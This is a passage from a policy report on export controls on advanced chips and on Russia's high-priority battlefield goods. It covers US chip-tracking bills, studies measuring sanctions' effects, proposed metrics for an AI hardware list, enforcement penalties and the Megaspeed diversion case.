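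The Semiconductor Industry Association publicly called the chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who sponsors the bill, said representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, had told him privately that the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account.

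Rehman, who has no legal training, worries about the weaker options. The bill calls for "periodic" audits, and Rehman sensibly points out that an owner who can predict the date can bring missing chips back, or borrow some, before the inspectors arrive. Random visits at short notice would be much harder to prepare for.

Without waiting for the law, Nvidia announced on 30 November that AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its free Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The software can track processors for American government audits, according to Faisal. It should help with customers who want to keep buying from Nvidia, but a smuggler's customer has already decided to do without Nvidia's support and might not install it.

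The other two bills would restrict what companies may sell. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B300, for at least 18 months. It would also give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking tools from ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan. It would give America's allies 150 days to bring their own controls into line, whereas the four partners negotiated their common list on Russia.

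### What a shared list would add

The CHPL is most useful for sales that need no licence. The Texas distributor would never have had to describe its microcontrollers to BIS, so a warning about tier 1 gave it a reason to ask questions that the law did not require. An exporter of H100s to Kazakhstan or Malaysia already has to apply for a licence and describe the buyer, so telling it that accelerators are sensitive would add almost nothing.

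Sales in the rest of the world are a better reason for a list. Many countries are outside both the American groups that need a licence and the five countries added in November. Chips can normally be sold there without a licence unless the buyer has ties to a restricted country. A reseller in such a country might sell them to another local firm, which sells them to a third. American officials cannot track the chips through all of these sales, although American law still applies to them. If the country belonged to an AI agreement, its own law could require each seller to identify the next owner and report the transfer, as Article 12gb requires European sellers to assess their risks.

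Common duties would also cover hardware that American law does not reach in the same way. Malaysia's permit applies to chips of American origin, and Huawei's accelerators are not American products. BIS did warn in May 2025 that using certain Ascend chips anywhere could violate its rules, because it presumes that Huawei's suppliers made them with American technology. A shared list would define accelerators by performance, regardless of maker. China might accept such a list more readily than one that allowed Nvidia's chips and banned Huawei's.

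Banks and freight firms would gain more from the list than exporters would. An exporter of accelerators knows the control number of its goods, but a bank in Dubai that receives $40 million for "IT equipment" probably does not. American banks can already use the key term of November 2023 to report a suspected chip smuggler. They would use it more often if they knew which products to look for and what to ask, such as whether the buyer has a data centre or enough electricity. A freight forwarder could require the declaration number of every accelerator before accepting a crate, as it already requires safety papers for lithium batteries.

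The list could also make requests to hubs easier to accept. Singapore and Malaysia now face demands from the United States, backed by threats, about chips that it restricts for its own security. If they had helped to write the list, they could act on their own commitments instead. The list would also let other members ask specific questions, such as how many accelerators entered Malaysia last year and how many its data centres declared. Refusing to answer would be harder to excuse than ignoring an American request.

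This benefit depends on the hubs joining. Kazakhstan had no part in the CHPL, and a group of chip-producing countries could repeat that mistake by writing a list before inviting Malaysia.

### Duplication and lawful trade

The first argument against a shared list is that companies already have many rules to follow. A company that sends accelerators to Singapore has to consider the control number, the licence requirement, the Entity List, the data-centre threshold and BIS's guidance, and may soon have to add a location mechanism. The Straits Times reported that the Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, opposes the bills in Congress partly because they would complicate export-control policy. Its members have an interest in selling more chips, but the objection would also apply to a new list. If the list only repeated 3A090 in other words, companies would have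 to check every product twice and might get conflicting answers.

The burden depends heavily on how broadly the members define the goods. In the invented hub discussed earlier, traders send 90,000 lawful shipments a month under the six customs codes for AI hardware. If each needed a certification that took half an hour to complete and check, the work would take 45,000 hours a month, or about 280 people, and most of the certifications would be for laptop parts. Limiting the requirement to goods worth at least $5,000 each would reduce the number of lawful shipments needing certification to 1,800 a month and the work to 900 hours, or fewer than six people, which seems tolerable.

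The trade-off is harder for networking equipment. Most network cards and switches need no licence for most destinations, so listing them would provide new information, as the CHPL does for microcontrollers. But the many ordinary buyers would have to do much of the paperwork, so asking manufacturers for sales totals by customer would be wiser than demanding a certification for every switch.

Banks also harm lawful trade. Executive Order 14114 gave them a reason to refuse payments they did not understand, and a list of AI hardware with heavy penalties could do the same. A university in Jakarta might have a licence to buy 64 accelerators and still find no bank willing to send the money. Large American cloud companies would not have this trouble, so the list could further concentrate AI hardware among the companies that already own most of it. Members could limit this by protecting a bank from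 penalties if it checked the declaration number and kept a record.

If location checks work well, they could replace much of the paperwork. Knowing that a chip is in Johor is better than having a signed promise that it will stay there. But a tracking law also needs to define which chips it covers, and every manufacturer has to take part. Millions of accelerators are already in use, and many may never get a tracking mechanism. Sales records would remain the main way to find out who has those chips.

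The objection about duplication is therefore right about the first sale of an American accelerator to a country for which the exporter needs a licence, but much weaker for resales, banks and hardware from other manufacturers. The members could avoid most of the duplication by accepting an existing licence in place of a new certification. The Texas distributor would then fill in only one set of papers for its H100s, while the reseller in a country without licences, who now fills in none, would have to complete the certification.

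## Measuring whether the list has worked

All this checking costs exporters and banks money, so it matters whether Russia now gets fewer of the listed goods. Russia stopped publishing detailed trade figures after the invasion, so researchers have to work out its imports from other records. Depending on which records they use, wartime imports of listed goods look either slightly below their prewar level or less than half of it. Neither estimate measures the effect of the list alone, because export controls already covered the listed goods and the United States was also threatening foreign banks.

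### Reconstructing Russia's imports

One way to estimate Russia's imports is to add up what every other country reports exporting to Russia under a given six-digit code, a method known as mirror statistics. The totals are slightly lower than Russia's own figures would be, because import values usually include freight and insurance.

For the KSE Institute's tracker, Risinger and Hilgenstock use the United Nations trade database, Comtrade, and fill some gaps with Chinese customs figures. They say these sources cover 97 to 98 per cent of Russia's imports. That share is for all imports, and coverage of the listed goods is probably worse, because investigators associate several of the missing countries with resale to Russia. The United Arab Emirates publishes no product-level figures, and an earlier KSE study traced about 5 per cent of Russia's listed imports in 2023 to it. When the tracker's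 first edition came out in April 2026, Kazakhstan's figures ended in February 2024. Thailand's ended in February 2025, its highest month on record, at $32 million.

Countries that do report have a reason to leave out some exports to Russia, since the sanctioning governments press them to trade less with it. A dealer can also declare Kazakhstan as the destination of goods that are unloaded in Russia, and the mirror statistics will then count them as Kazakh imports. Most of these errors make Russia's imports look smaller than they are. Risinger and Hilgenstock compared Comtrade with Russian customs records and found under-reporting too large for freight costs to explain. China and Hong Kong were two important sources of the difference.

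Those Russian records are the main alternative. They list individual shipments and reach researchers through unofficial channels. They have been incomplete since 2023, so the coverage of studies that depend on them ends that year.

### How far imports have fallen

In the tracker's July edition, Risinger and Hilgenstock report that the value of Russia's total imports of listed goods fell by more than half for an extended period. Direct exports from the sanctioning countries have almost disappeared. China supplied 25 to 30 per cent of the listed goods before the war and now supplies at least 75 per cent of the reported total.

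The KSE Institute's own earlier study gives a very different impression. Bilousova and colleagues found that Russia imported $932 million of listed goods a month from January to October 2023, only 10 per cent less than the average of $1.04 billion from January 2021 to February 2022. (Their total for those ten months, $8.77 billion, works out at $877 million a month, which would make the fall nearer 16 per cent.)

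Much of the disagreement probably arises because Bilousova and colleagues used the Russian shipment records, which include goods that the exporting country never reported. The missing Emirati figures are too small to account for the gap, so under-reporting elsewhere must matter more. The dates also differ. Risinger and Hilgenstock's "extended period" may not refer to 2023, and the Russian records also show an earlier fall of 45.5 per cent from March to July 2022, before Russia found new suppliers.

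The change in the list explains none of it. The 2024 study covered 45 codes and the tracker covers 50. The five added codes are for machine tools and their parts, the only tier in which Russia has increased its imports, so adding them should have made the fall look smaller.

The result also depends on the baseline. Russia stocked up before the invasion, and its imports of listed goods averaged $1.59 billion a month in the last quarter of 2021. Dutch exports of top-tier chips to Russia averaged about $20 million a month in 2021 but reached $63 million that December. Excluding the last quarter of 2021 lowers the pre-war average for listed goods to about $890 million a month, which puts imports in 2023 about 5 per cent above the pre-war level. The Russian records are the better guide for 2023, and they show that Russia spent about as much on listed goods as in a normal year. The mirror statistics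 are more useful for measuring later changes, as long as under-reporting stays fairly constant.

Two studies of sanctioned goods in general produced estimates that fall between the KSE results. In *Trade Sanctions*, Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues (2025) combined Russian customs records with a hand-made database of which country banned which product, and when. They used difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in imports of sanctioned products with the change in imports of unsanctioned ones, to remove any effect the war had on all trade.

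On this measure, Russia's imports of products from countries that had banned their sale fell by 55 per cent, and the drop had reached 72 per cent by the end of 2023. Egorov and colleagues give 62 per cent in a summary published by the Bank of Finland, where the comparison also includes sanctioned goods from countries friendly to Russia. When they also counted what Russia bought through other countries, the fall in total imports of sanctioned products was 27 per cent. A stricter version, which dates the effect for each product from the month of its first ban, gives 18 per cent.

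Korhonen and Simola (2024), in *High-priority battlefield items and television sets*, also arrive at 27 per cent, using mirror statistics for machinery and electronics from 40 countries. But they simply compare total values in 2023 and 2021, so the match with Egorov and colleagues is partly luck.

| Study | Source of the figures | Goods | Change in total imports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilousova and colleagues | Russian customs records | 45 listed codes | Down 10% in January–October 2023 |
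| Risinger and Hilgenstock | Other countries' exports | 50 listed codes | Down by more than half for an extended period |
| Egorov and colleagues | Russian customs records | All sanctioned products | Down 27% relative to other products, through 2023 |
| Korhonen and Simola | Other countries' exports | Sanctioned machinery and electronics | Down 27% from 2021 to 2023 |

Egorov and colleagues repeated their analysis with mirror statistics and found an even larger fall than in the Russian records. They take this as reassurance that the fall is real, but under-reporting by intermediary countries of their sales to Russia would also produce a larger fall.

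Researchers also disagree about where the replacements came from. Ito (2026), in *EU's Export Embargoes on Russia*, analysed Comtrade figures for 2019 to 2024 and found only limited evidence that European goods went to Russia through third countries. He thinks countries such as China, India and Türkiye mostly took over as suppliers. By contrast, Egorov and colleagues found that the increase in imports from friendly countries consisted almost entirely of goods made elsewhere, about two-thirds of them in sanctioning countries.

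The Russian records are better evidence here because they give the country of manufacture as well as the country of shipment. Ito had to infer resale from changes in two separate trade flows. He also looked only for goods that had left the EU, so he would miss an American chip that went from a factory in Taiwan to a dealer in China.

### The goods that matter most

The results for the goods Russia most needs look worse for the sanctioning countries than the averages do. Egorov and colleagues report that semiconductor imports in the Russian records eventually rose to roughly twice their 2021 level. The two customs headings they added up include the whole top tier of the CHPL. Korhonen and Simola mention an earlier comparison in which Russian records and mirror statistics showed similar trends for technology goods, except semiconductors. Mirror statistics therefore seem least reliable for the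 goods that the four partners ranked highest.

Egorov and colleagues warn against reading too much into the doubling, since the war also increased Russia's demand for chips. Without the controls, imports might have tripled. But they also found no significant fall in imports when they applied their main method to a list of critical components. They built that list from the Ukrainian intelligence database of parts found in weapons and its records of machinery used to make them, and matched the entries to customs codes by hand and with GPT-4o. If anything, imports of these goods rose relative to others. Emlinger and Lefebvre (2025) report a similar pattern in *Working Around Sanctions*. Non-sanctioning countries fully replaced the lost supply for a third of sanctioned products, but for two-thirds of the strategic ones.

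Russia probably gave these parts priority and left other buyers short. Egorov and colleagues found that firms which had relied on imports that later came under sanctions lost about 14 per cent of their revenue relative to similar firms. Military suppliers among them did about as badly as the rest. Yet Bilousova and colleagues report a Ukrainian government estimate that Russia's missile production rose from about 50 a month in 2022 to about 115 a month at the end of 2023. The controls evidently made Russian industry poorer and may have limited missile production, but they did not stop it from more than doubling.

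### What Russia pays

A fall in spending understates the fall in the quantity of goods bought if prices have risen. If Russia spends 10 per cent less on bearings and each costs 50 per cent more, it gets 0.9 ÷ 1.5 = 0.6 times as many, a fall of 40 per cent.

*From sanctions to price surges* (Korhonen and Simola, 2025) found large increases in the prices Russia paid for controlled goods, even from countries that had imposed no sanctions. China charged Russia 87 per cent more on average for export-controlled goods in 2024 than in 2021, while the price of similar goods sent elsewhere rose by 9 per cent. According to Ukrinform's *China raises prices on military-related exports to Russia due to sanctions*, the value of Chinese ball bearings sold to Russia rose by 76 per cent over those years, but the volume fell by 13 per cent. Each unit of volume therefore cost about twice as much (1.76 ÷ 0.87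 ≈ 2.02), and the rise in value alone would have wrongly suggested that Russia was getting more bearings.

The KSE tracker measures a price *premium*, the percentage by which Russia pays more than other buyers. Risinger and Hilgenstock report that Russia paid China a premium of around 300 per cent for listed goods in 2025, but that its premium over world prices was below 50 per cent for most of the war. The two figures are compatible because they are measured against different benchmarks.

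Suppose countries other than Russia buy 500 machine parts from China at $1 each and 500 from other exporters at $5 each, paying an average of $3. Russia buys 75 parts from China at $4 each and 25 from other suppliers at $3 each.

- **Compared with China's other customers**, Russia pays $4 instead of $1 for Chinese parts, a premium of 300 per cent.
- **Compared with the world**, Russia pays an average of (75 × $4 + 25 × $3) ÷ 100 = $3.75 instead of $3, a premium of 25 per cent.

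If the goods are the same, the larger premium shows how much worse China treats Russia than its other customers. The smaller one is closer to the extra cost that Russia bears. But the goods may well differ, because one customs code can cover both a cheap part and a precise one, and Russian factories may buy the better kind. Russia was already paying China a premium in 2021, which Risinger and Hilgenstock think could reflect a preference for better parts, small orders or China's stronger bargaining position.

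That earlier premium also helps reconcile the tracker with Korhonen and Simola, who measure a change over time. By their figures, China's prices to Russia rose by about 72 per cent relative to its prices elsewhere (1.87 ÷ 1.09 ≈ 1.72). If the premium started at about 130 per cent, an increase of that size would bring it to 300 per cent. The two studies cover somewhat different goods and years, so this is only a rough check.

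Egorov and colleagues, however, found no relative rise in the value per kilogram of sanctioned products through 2023. Chinese suppliers could still have raised their prices. If Russia used to buy a German pump for $10 and now buys a Chinese one for $6, the average price it pays has fallen, even if the Chinese maker used to charge $3. Egorov and colleagues suggest that lower quality or cheaper varieties could explain their result. Emlinger and Lefebvre likewise found that the new suppliers after 2022 were cheaper, although Russia's import price index rose by 15.7 per cent between the first and second quarters of that year.

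The premiums also do not follow the ranking of the tiers. Among the goods Russia buys from China, tiers 1 and 2 carry the smallest premiums, while the premium for machine tools, which the partners put in the last tier, settled near 300 per cent. This may be because many small dealers compete to sell chips, whereas Russia has almost nowhere but China to buy a precise lathe. If so, the controls put more pressure on machine tools than on any other listed goods.

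### Separating the list from controls and threats

None of these studies isolates the effect of the list, but two show much larger falls in exports of listed goods than of other sanctioned goods. Korhonen and Simola found that direct exports of listed goods from sanctioning countries fell by about 98 per cent relative to unsanctioned products, against 75 per cent for other goods with both civilian and military uses. Ito found that the EU's exports of listed goods fell by 93 per cent, against 73 per cent for everything under embargo.

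The extra 20 points or so should not be credited to the list, because both studies date the effect from early 2022, more than a year before the partners published any codes. The studies use the list only to define a group of goods. Trade in those goods may have fallen furthest because governments and exporters already knew which were most dangerous. When Korhonen and Simola left out the EU, the result for listed goods hardly changed, while the effect on many other sanctioned goods became much weaker. They take this as a sign that the sanctioning countries coordinated most closely on military goods.

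The timing gives another reason for doubt. Korhonen and Simola also estimated the effect month by month, for listed goods and other dual-use goods together. Converted into percentages, their figures put direct exports about 74 per cent below the expected level in January 2023 and 89 per cent below it in April. BIS published its first nine codes on 19 May, and by December the gap was 85 per cent, slightly smaller than in April. These figures show no sign of an effect from publication, although the partners may have shared the codes privately beforehand and there was little direct trade left to stop.

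The list should have had more influence on resales through third countries, where exporters and banks had more to discover. In their main estimate, which weights small and large product lines equally, Korhonen and Simola found that non-sanctioning countries' exports of listed goods to Russia rose by about 110 per cent more than exports of unsanctioned goods. The increase disappears with a method that gives large trade flows more weight, so resales of many minor items probably multiplied while the biggest flows did not. Since the data cover the whole period from March 2022, they cannot show whether the list slowed resales.

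Threats are easier to see in the figures, at least in one case. In 2023 Russia imported between $1 million and $10 million a month of tier 3.A goods, such as electronic components and digital cameras, from India. Risinger and Hilgenstock describe what happened the following year:

1. Imports rose to $69 million in June 2024.
2. In July the US deputy Treasury secretary reportedly wrote to the Indian Banks' Association with a thinly veiled threat against banks that financed sensitive trade with Russia.
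3. Imports reached $137 million in August, second only to those from China.
4. In September they fell to $7 million.

The list cannot explain this sequence, because it had not changed since February and had not visibly prevented the increase. The threat is the most likely explanation for the collapse. The delay of a month or two is consistent with this, since banks would probably have completed payments for goods already on order. However, this is only one episode, and other explanations are possible. Risinger and Hilgenstock think efforts by Russia and India to balance their trade also played a smaller part, and a few large orders could have produced the peak. Russia may also have bought the same goods elsewhere in September.

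They mention similar warnings and changes in behaviour in Central Asia. But the premium that Russia paid China did not rise immediately after December 2023, when the United States authorised sanctions on foreign banks. A threat may work better on India's banks, which have a lot of Western business to lose, than on small Chinese banks that have little.

The list could still have made the threat more effective by identifying the goods for banks to look for. Such an indirect effect, through other measures, would be much harder to detect than an effect of the list alone.

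Researchers could run a better test by comparing exports of newly listed goods to intermediary countries with exports of similar goods that were controlled but not listed. The partners added seven codes to the list in September 2023 and five more in February 2024. These goods were already controlled, so listing them was the main legal change for American exporters. Suppose monthly exports of a newly listed bearing fell from 100 tonnes to 60, while those of an unlisted bearing fell from 100 to 80. The list would then account for 20 tonnes of the fall, provided that exports of both would otherwise have fallen by the same amount.

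That condition is doubtful, because the partners presumably added codes that already worried them. Twelve codes is also a small sample, and for European exporters the list soon brought legal duties as well as a warning. But even an imprecise result would be more informative about the list than the present studies are.

### Measures for an AI list

The makers of a priority list of AI hardware could avoid some of these problems by deciding what to measure before they publish it. The most useful measures would be the resale price of accelerators, the number that enter transshipment hubs, and the number installed compared with the number declared.

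One measure of whether the list has worked is how much more smuggled hardware costs than the same hardware sold legally. If a server with eight accelerators costs $300,000 in a country where anyone may buy it and $450,000 from a smuggler in a country under restrictions, the smuggler's premium is 50 per cent. This measure suits accelerators better than the goods on the CHPL because an H100 is the same product everywhere, so differences in quality cannot distort the comparison. The price also reflects smuggled hardware that inspectors never find. Investigators could collect prices from dealers' offers, court records and the rates data centres charge to rent out each model.

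A higher premium does not always mean better enforcement, however. It would also rise if a new kind of AI model increased demand for chips, and fall if Huawei released a good substitute. The premium therefore has to be read together with an estimate of the volume.

| | Smuggled volume falls | Smuggled volume rises |
|---|---|---|
| **Premium rises** | Smuggling has become harder | Demand is growing |
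| **Premium falls** | Demand is weakening, perhaps because of substitutes | Smuggling has become easier |

Each cell gives the main cause, but two causes can operate at once. For example, if smuggling becomes harder while demand grows, the premium will rise, but the volume could rise or fall.

**Volumes into hubs.** Governments should count accelerators by model, because dollar values mix changes in price with changes in quantity, and customs codes cover too many other products. The number entering a hub should equal the number that leave, are installed or are added to dealers' stocks. If 40,000 accelerators enter a country in a year, 5,000 leave, data centres install 31,000 and dealers' stocks rise by 1,000, then 3,000 are unaccounted for.

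The Indian episode suggests adding up these figures for all the hubs before claiming success. If the unexplained number falls by 3,000 in Malaysia and rises by 2,500 in Thailand, the smugglers have mostly changed their route. The sum will be too low if a hub publishes no figures, as is now the case in the United Arab Emirates, so members would need to make reporting a condition of buying the hardware.

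Comparing manufacturers' deliveries with owners' declarations, as suggested earlier, only checks one set of papers against another, so inspectors also have to check that the chips are there. A fairly small random sample of serial numbers is enough for this. If inspectors look for 300 accelerators out of 10,000 and find every one, they can be 95 per cent confident that no more than about 1 per cent, or 100 accelerators, are missing. (The general rule, when nothing is missing from the sample, is that this limit is three divided by the sample size.) To lower the limit to 0.1 per cent, they would have to check nearly 3,000, which may be practical only if the chips can report their own serial numbers securely.

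Sampling of this kind detects chips that have left a declared site. It gives no information about undeclared data centres, so inspectors would need other evidence there, such as unusual electricity use. The resale price of the hardware would show whether it was still reaching buyers who don't declare their sites.

The parties should start collecting data for all three measures at least a year before the list takes effect, and preferably before they announce it. Buyers who expect the list will stock up, as Russia did in late 2021, and a baseline that includes those purchases will make the list look more effective than it is.

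The parties could also test the list itself. In the lowest tier, which covers ordinary fast network cards and switches, they could list a random half of the models first and the rest six months later. If diversion of the first half fell more than diversion of the second during those six months, they could credit the list, because the models were split at random. Smugglers might switch to the unlisted models, which would exaggerate the difference, so the parties should also check whether sales of those models jump. Running the same experiment with top-tier accelerators would be reckless, because smugglers would learn which chips were not yet being watched.

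Governments would also have to keep a dated record of every warning they give to a bank or a hub, including private ones, and share it with whoever evaluates the list. If the press had not reported the letter to India's banks, researchers would have seen $130 million of monthly trade disappear in September 2024 and might have credited the list with the drop.

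## How listed goods still get through

Russia's drone and missile plants still obtain many of the goods on the CHPL. China, which takes no part in the controls, now makes some of them. Resellers in Hong Kong and elsewhere pass on Western goods that Chinese companies can't match. The United States has imposed few penalties for exports to Russia since early 2025. Adding codes to the list would change little, because these problems stem mostly from the obligations attached to it and the politics around it.

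### Chinese replacements

Russia has found an almost complete replacement for the static converters, such as the power supplies in electronic equipment, that it used to buy from countries that now control exports to it. In 2021 those countries and China supplied about equal amounts. By 2025 China accounted for 95 per cent of the reported supply, according to Risinger and Hilgenstock.

A rising Chinese share can also hide a shortage. For parts of transmitters, radar sets and displays (HS code 8529.90), China's share rose from 39 to 81 per cent even though the value of its exports fell by more than half, because other suppliers' sales fell even faster. Since China's sales roughly halved while its share roughly doubled, Russia's total imports under this code must have fallen by about three-quarters.

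The mix of parts in Russian drones depends on the model. *Russia's newest strike drones still depend on Western technology* (Shumlianskyi, 2026) reports that Chinese parts made up 65 per cent of the foreign electronics identified in the older Geran-2 by May 2026. But the Geran-4 shot down on 12 August had 76 American parts out of 98, or 78 per cent, and a Geran-5 from September had 81 out of 115, or 70 per cent. Russian engineers may begin a new design with familiar American chips and replace them over the years. If so, the American share in these two models should soon start to fall.

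Both new drones also have flight computers that a Chinese manufacturer builds with Western chips specially for Russia's Alabuga plant. An American distributor that supplies such a manufacturer sees an ordinary sale to a Chinese electronics company. The chip then leaves China as part of a computer, possibly under a different customs code, so trade statistics would show a Chinese product going to Russia, not an American one.

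The list names the right goods, but China supplies them because its own law allows it to, and it would continue to do so if the partners listed 500 codes instead of 50. The possible remedies are political. The partners could threaten Chinese banks and companies, or try to persuade China to restrict the goods itself.

### China's controls on drone parts

China recently did restrict some of them. Since 18 November 2026 its exporters have needed a licence to send certain drone parts abroad. According to Militarnyi's *China Restricts Exports of Drone Components* (2026), the rules cover:

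- jet engines with a thrust of 400 newtons or more, and other drone engines above 16 kilowatts;
- radio modules that transmit at one watt or more, or that can control more than ten drones;
- high-power brushless motors and the controllers that set their speed;
- autopilots, some complete drones and the technology to make them.

Vlasiuk, Ukraine's sanctions commissioner, thanked China and said Ukraine had given it detailed information about the parts and their Chinese makers, according to The Moscow Times' *China Tightens Export Controls on Drone Parts Used by Russia* (2026). So evidence from wreckage may have influenced China, which has refused to join the sanctions. Diplomacy may have mattered just as much, because the rules took effect on the day Vladimir Putin arrived in Shenzhen for talks with Xi Jinping and Donald Trump. The Chinese military's equipment department had co-signed the decision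 a month earlier, which suggests China also had its own security reasons.

The rules leave out several parts that Russia uses, including navigation modules, the Geran-2's jam-resistant antennas and the small motors that move the Geran-4's control surfaces. According to Shumlianskyi, Alabuga has also begun to assemble engines from Chinese parts instead of relying on finished ones. A rule that covers only engines may therefore miss shipments of engine parts such as pumps and filters.

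China can also grant the licences. The requirement applies to exports in general, so China could refuse Russian buyers or Ukrainian drone makers, who also use Chinese motors. It is too early to know what China will do. Wreckage from 2027 should help show this, if the engines and radio modules in it carry dates.

China accepted that particular goods needed control, though it set the thresholds itself and did so without endorsing anyone's sanctions. This is still a meaningful concession, because Russia now gets nearly 90 per cent of its restricted technology from China, up from 80 per cent a year earlier, according to a Bloomberg report cited by The Moscow Times. An AI agreement might get further with China by asking it to write its own controls on particular goods than by asking it to adopt an American list.

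### Hong Kong and Kazakhstan

China has not replaced Western integrated circuits the way it replaced converters. Hong Kong took over the volumes of processors (8542.31) and miscellaneous integrated circuits (8542.39) that the sanctioning countries used to supply. Risinger and Hilgenstock think resold Western products may still make up most of these volumes.

The evidence on Kazakhstan is weaker, with little sign that the sanctioning countries' former trade with Russia now runs through the Eurasian Economic Union on a large scale. But two tiers stand out. In tier 2, nearly all of the increase in exports to the union falls under a single code, 8517.62, for network equipment. The increase comes mainly from Sweden, the United States and Latvia. Kazakhstan is the most common destination in suspected schemes of this kind.

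Some of this equipment has probably gone on to Russia, but part of the increase could be ordinary sales to Kazakh telephone companies, since Sweden is home to Ericsson and Latvia to the router maker MikroTik. Some of those companies may once have bought through distributors in Moscow and now have to import directly. The Netherlands was Russia's main supplier of network equipment before the war, but its exports to the union show no similar rise, which would be odd if Russian buyers had simply rerouted their old orders. Manufacturers could settle the question more easily than customs officers, since much of this equipment connects to their servers for software updates.

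In both places the main weakness is that most of the duties attached to the listed codes end with the first sale. Vlasiuk says that Western parts usually pass through three or four intermediaries on their way to Russia, according to YAC News' *U.S. chips made in 2026 found in Russian attack drone* (2026). Suppose a consignment is sold four times, a different bank handles each payment, and each bank that checks has an independent 20 per cent chance of noticing a problem. The chance of detecting the chain is then 20 per cent if only the first bank checks and 59 per cent (1 − 0.8⁴) if all four do. The duties should therefore pass to each new buyer along with the goods.

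That needs the hubs' consent, which is a political matter. Ukraine's prosecutors have sent foreign governments 28 requests for legal assistance, YAC News reports, and can only wait for the answers. Governments also consider their own wider interests when they judge hubs. In July 2026 BIS moved the United Arab Emirates to one of its most trusted groups of countries and allowed the Emirati government and approved companies to receive AI chips without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates* gives several reasons, including the country's military partnership with the United States and its commitment to prevent diversion. Outsiders will find it hard to check that commitment while the country publishes no trade figures by product.

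### American penalties since January 2025

American law still forbids most of this trade, so the law's effect depends partly on whether the government punishes violations. YAC News, citing a table by the law firm Gibson Dunn, counts six penalties that BIS has imposed on companies since January 2025 over exports to Russia, totaling $5.6 million. That total looks right, because the four cases below add up to about $4.45 million, which would leave about $1.15 million for the other two.

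| Company | Penalty | Exports | Value of the exports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haas Automation (January 2025) | $1.5 million | Machine-tool parts, to Russia and China | $29,254 |
| Andritz (July 2025) | $1.58 million | Plates for paper-pulp machines | $3.15 million |
| Hallewell Ventures (September 2025) | $0.37 million | A business jet | – |
| Container Manufacturing (August 2026) | $1 million | Parts for drinks-can machinery | $264,721 |

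None of the four companies was punished for selling Russia goods that were on the CHPL at the time. Haas, whose penalty the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced on 17 January 2025, sold machine-tool parts of a kind now in the list's last tier, but BIS dates its Russian sales to 2020 and 2021. According to BIS's *Order Relating to Andritz, Inc*, there is no evidence that Andritz's plates had any military use. Hallewell's offence was to fly a jet with American engines from the Maldives to Russia in March 2022, according to Akin Gump's *New Updates for 03-Oct-2025* (2025).

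A slightly older case did involve listed goods. In December 2024 BIS fined the Californian company Integra $3.3 million, with almost half suspended, for 94 shipments of transistors and related products to Russia. Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Imposes Penalty Against Integra Technologies, Inc. for Unlicensed Shipments* (2024) explains that the transistors came under export control in February 2023 and were added to the CHPL in July. Integra had no procedure for following rule changes and did not notice either one until October. The list is meant to warn exporters like Integra, which sold openly to Russian customers, but the company missed it for three months.

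BIS has not become lenient in general. In the same period it fined Applied Materials $252 million, Cadence $95 million and Bosch $36 million for supplying Chinese companies, about 68 times the Russian total. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress that its penalties had risen more than 18-fold from 2024 to 2025. The Chinese cases drew larger fines because they involved much more valuable goods. The Russian penalties were still large relative to the goods involved, with Andritz and Bosch each paying half the value of what they had shipped and Container Manufacturing paying nearly four times the value.

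Cases also take years. Applied Materials paid a penalty in 2026 for shipments in 2021 and 2022, so penalties for sales to Russia in 2023 and 2024 may still come. But fewer officials are now looking for violations. On 5 February 2025 the Justice Department disbanded Task Force KleptoCapture, its unit for enforcing sanctions and export controls against Russia, and Attorney General Pam Bondi redirected its resources to fighting drug cartels and other criminal organisations. BIS also stopped adding names to its Entity List for more than a year. Miller & Chevalier (2026), a law firm, counted 143 additions between March and October 2025 and none in the first half of 2026.

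The Container Manufacturing case shows how trade can continue when the government is slow to act. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Container Manufacturing Ltd* (2026), the company's bank refused two payments from its Russian customer in December 2024 because of the embargo. The nine-employee company then asked the customer whether one of its partners could place the orders instead. A Turkish company paid, new documents named it as the final user, and two more shipments left in March 2025. The bureau contacted Container Manufacturing only around the time of those last shipments, nearly two years after the first violation.

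This problem is political, and changing the codes or the duties would not fix it. The partners could at least make a decline in enforcement visible by publishing each year how many investigations, penalties and inspections concerned listed goods. Europe, Britain and Japan could then see that American enforcement was weakening and complain. They could not easily replace it, though, because most of the foreign parts in Russia's newest drones come from American companies.

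### Megaspeed

A list of AI hardware would have the same weaknesses, and the case of Megaspeed adds another. The company, which runs data centres in Singapore, bought large numbers of Nvidia's accelerators, and in 2024 American officials opened an inquiry into whether it had passed restricted chips to buyers in China. In May 2025 they asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed, according to *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). In June Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed's site and interviewed its chief executive.

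In November 2026 BIS put Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on the Entity List, citing a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diverting advanced chips. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that BIS did not state in the rule that any diversion had occurred. Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) reports that the Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation into Megaspeed. No charges had been reported by 11 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026), and Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing.

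A list of goods would not have helped much. Nvidia and BIS both knew that the chips were sensitive, and the chips already had a control number. They needed to know who ultimately owned the customer. Before the chip rule of November 2026, a genuinely Singaporean company could normally buy advanced accelerators without a licence, while one whose ultimate parent had its headquarters in China could not. The same crate of H100s could therefore be legal for one buyer and illegal for another, and an officer could not tell which from the customs code or the TPP.

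A list could have helped a little. It might have led a bank or a freight forwarder to ask questions before 2024. If it had come with a duty to declare serial numbers, the inspectors in June 2025 could have checked the machines against a record. That would have shown whether chips were missing, but not whose money had bought them.

Unlike a list of goods, the Entity List names customers. It covers everything subject to the American regulations, including screws and office chairs, with a presumption that BIS will refuse a licence. This suits a case like Megaspeed's, but a list of names goes out of date faster than a list of goods because anyone can register a new company in a few days.

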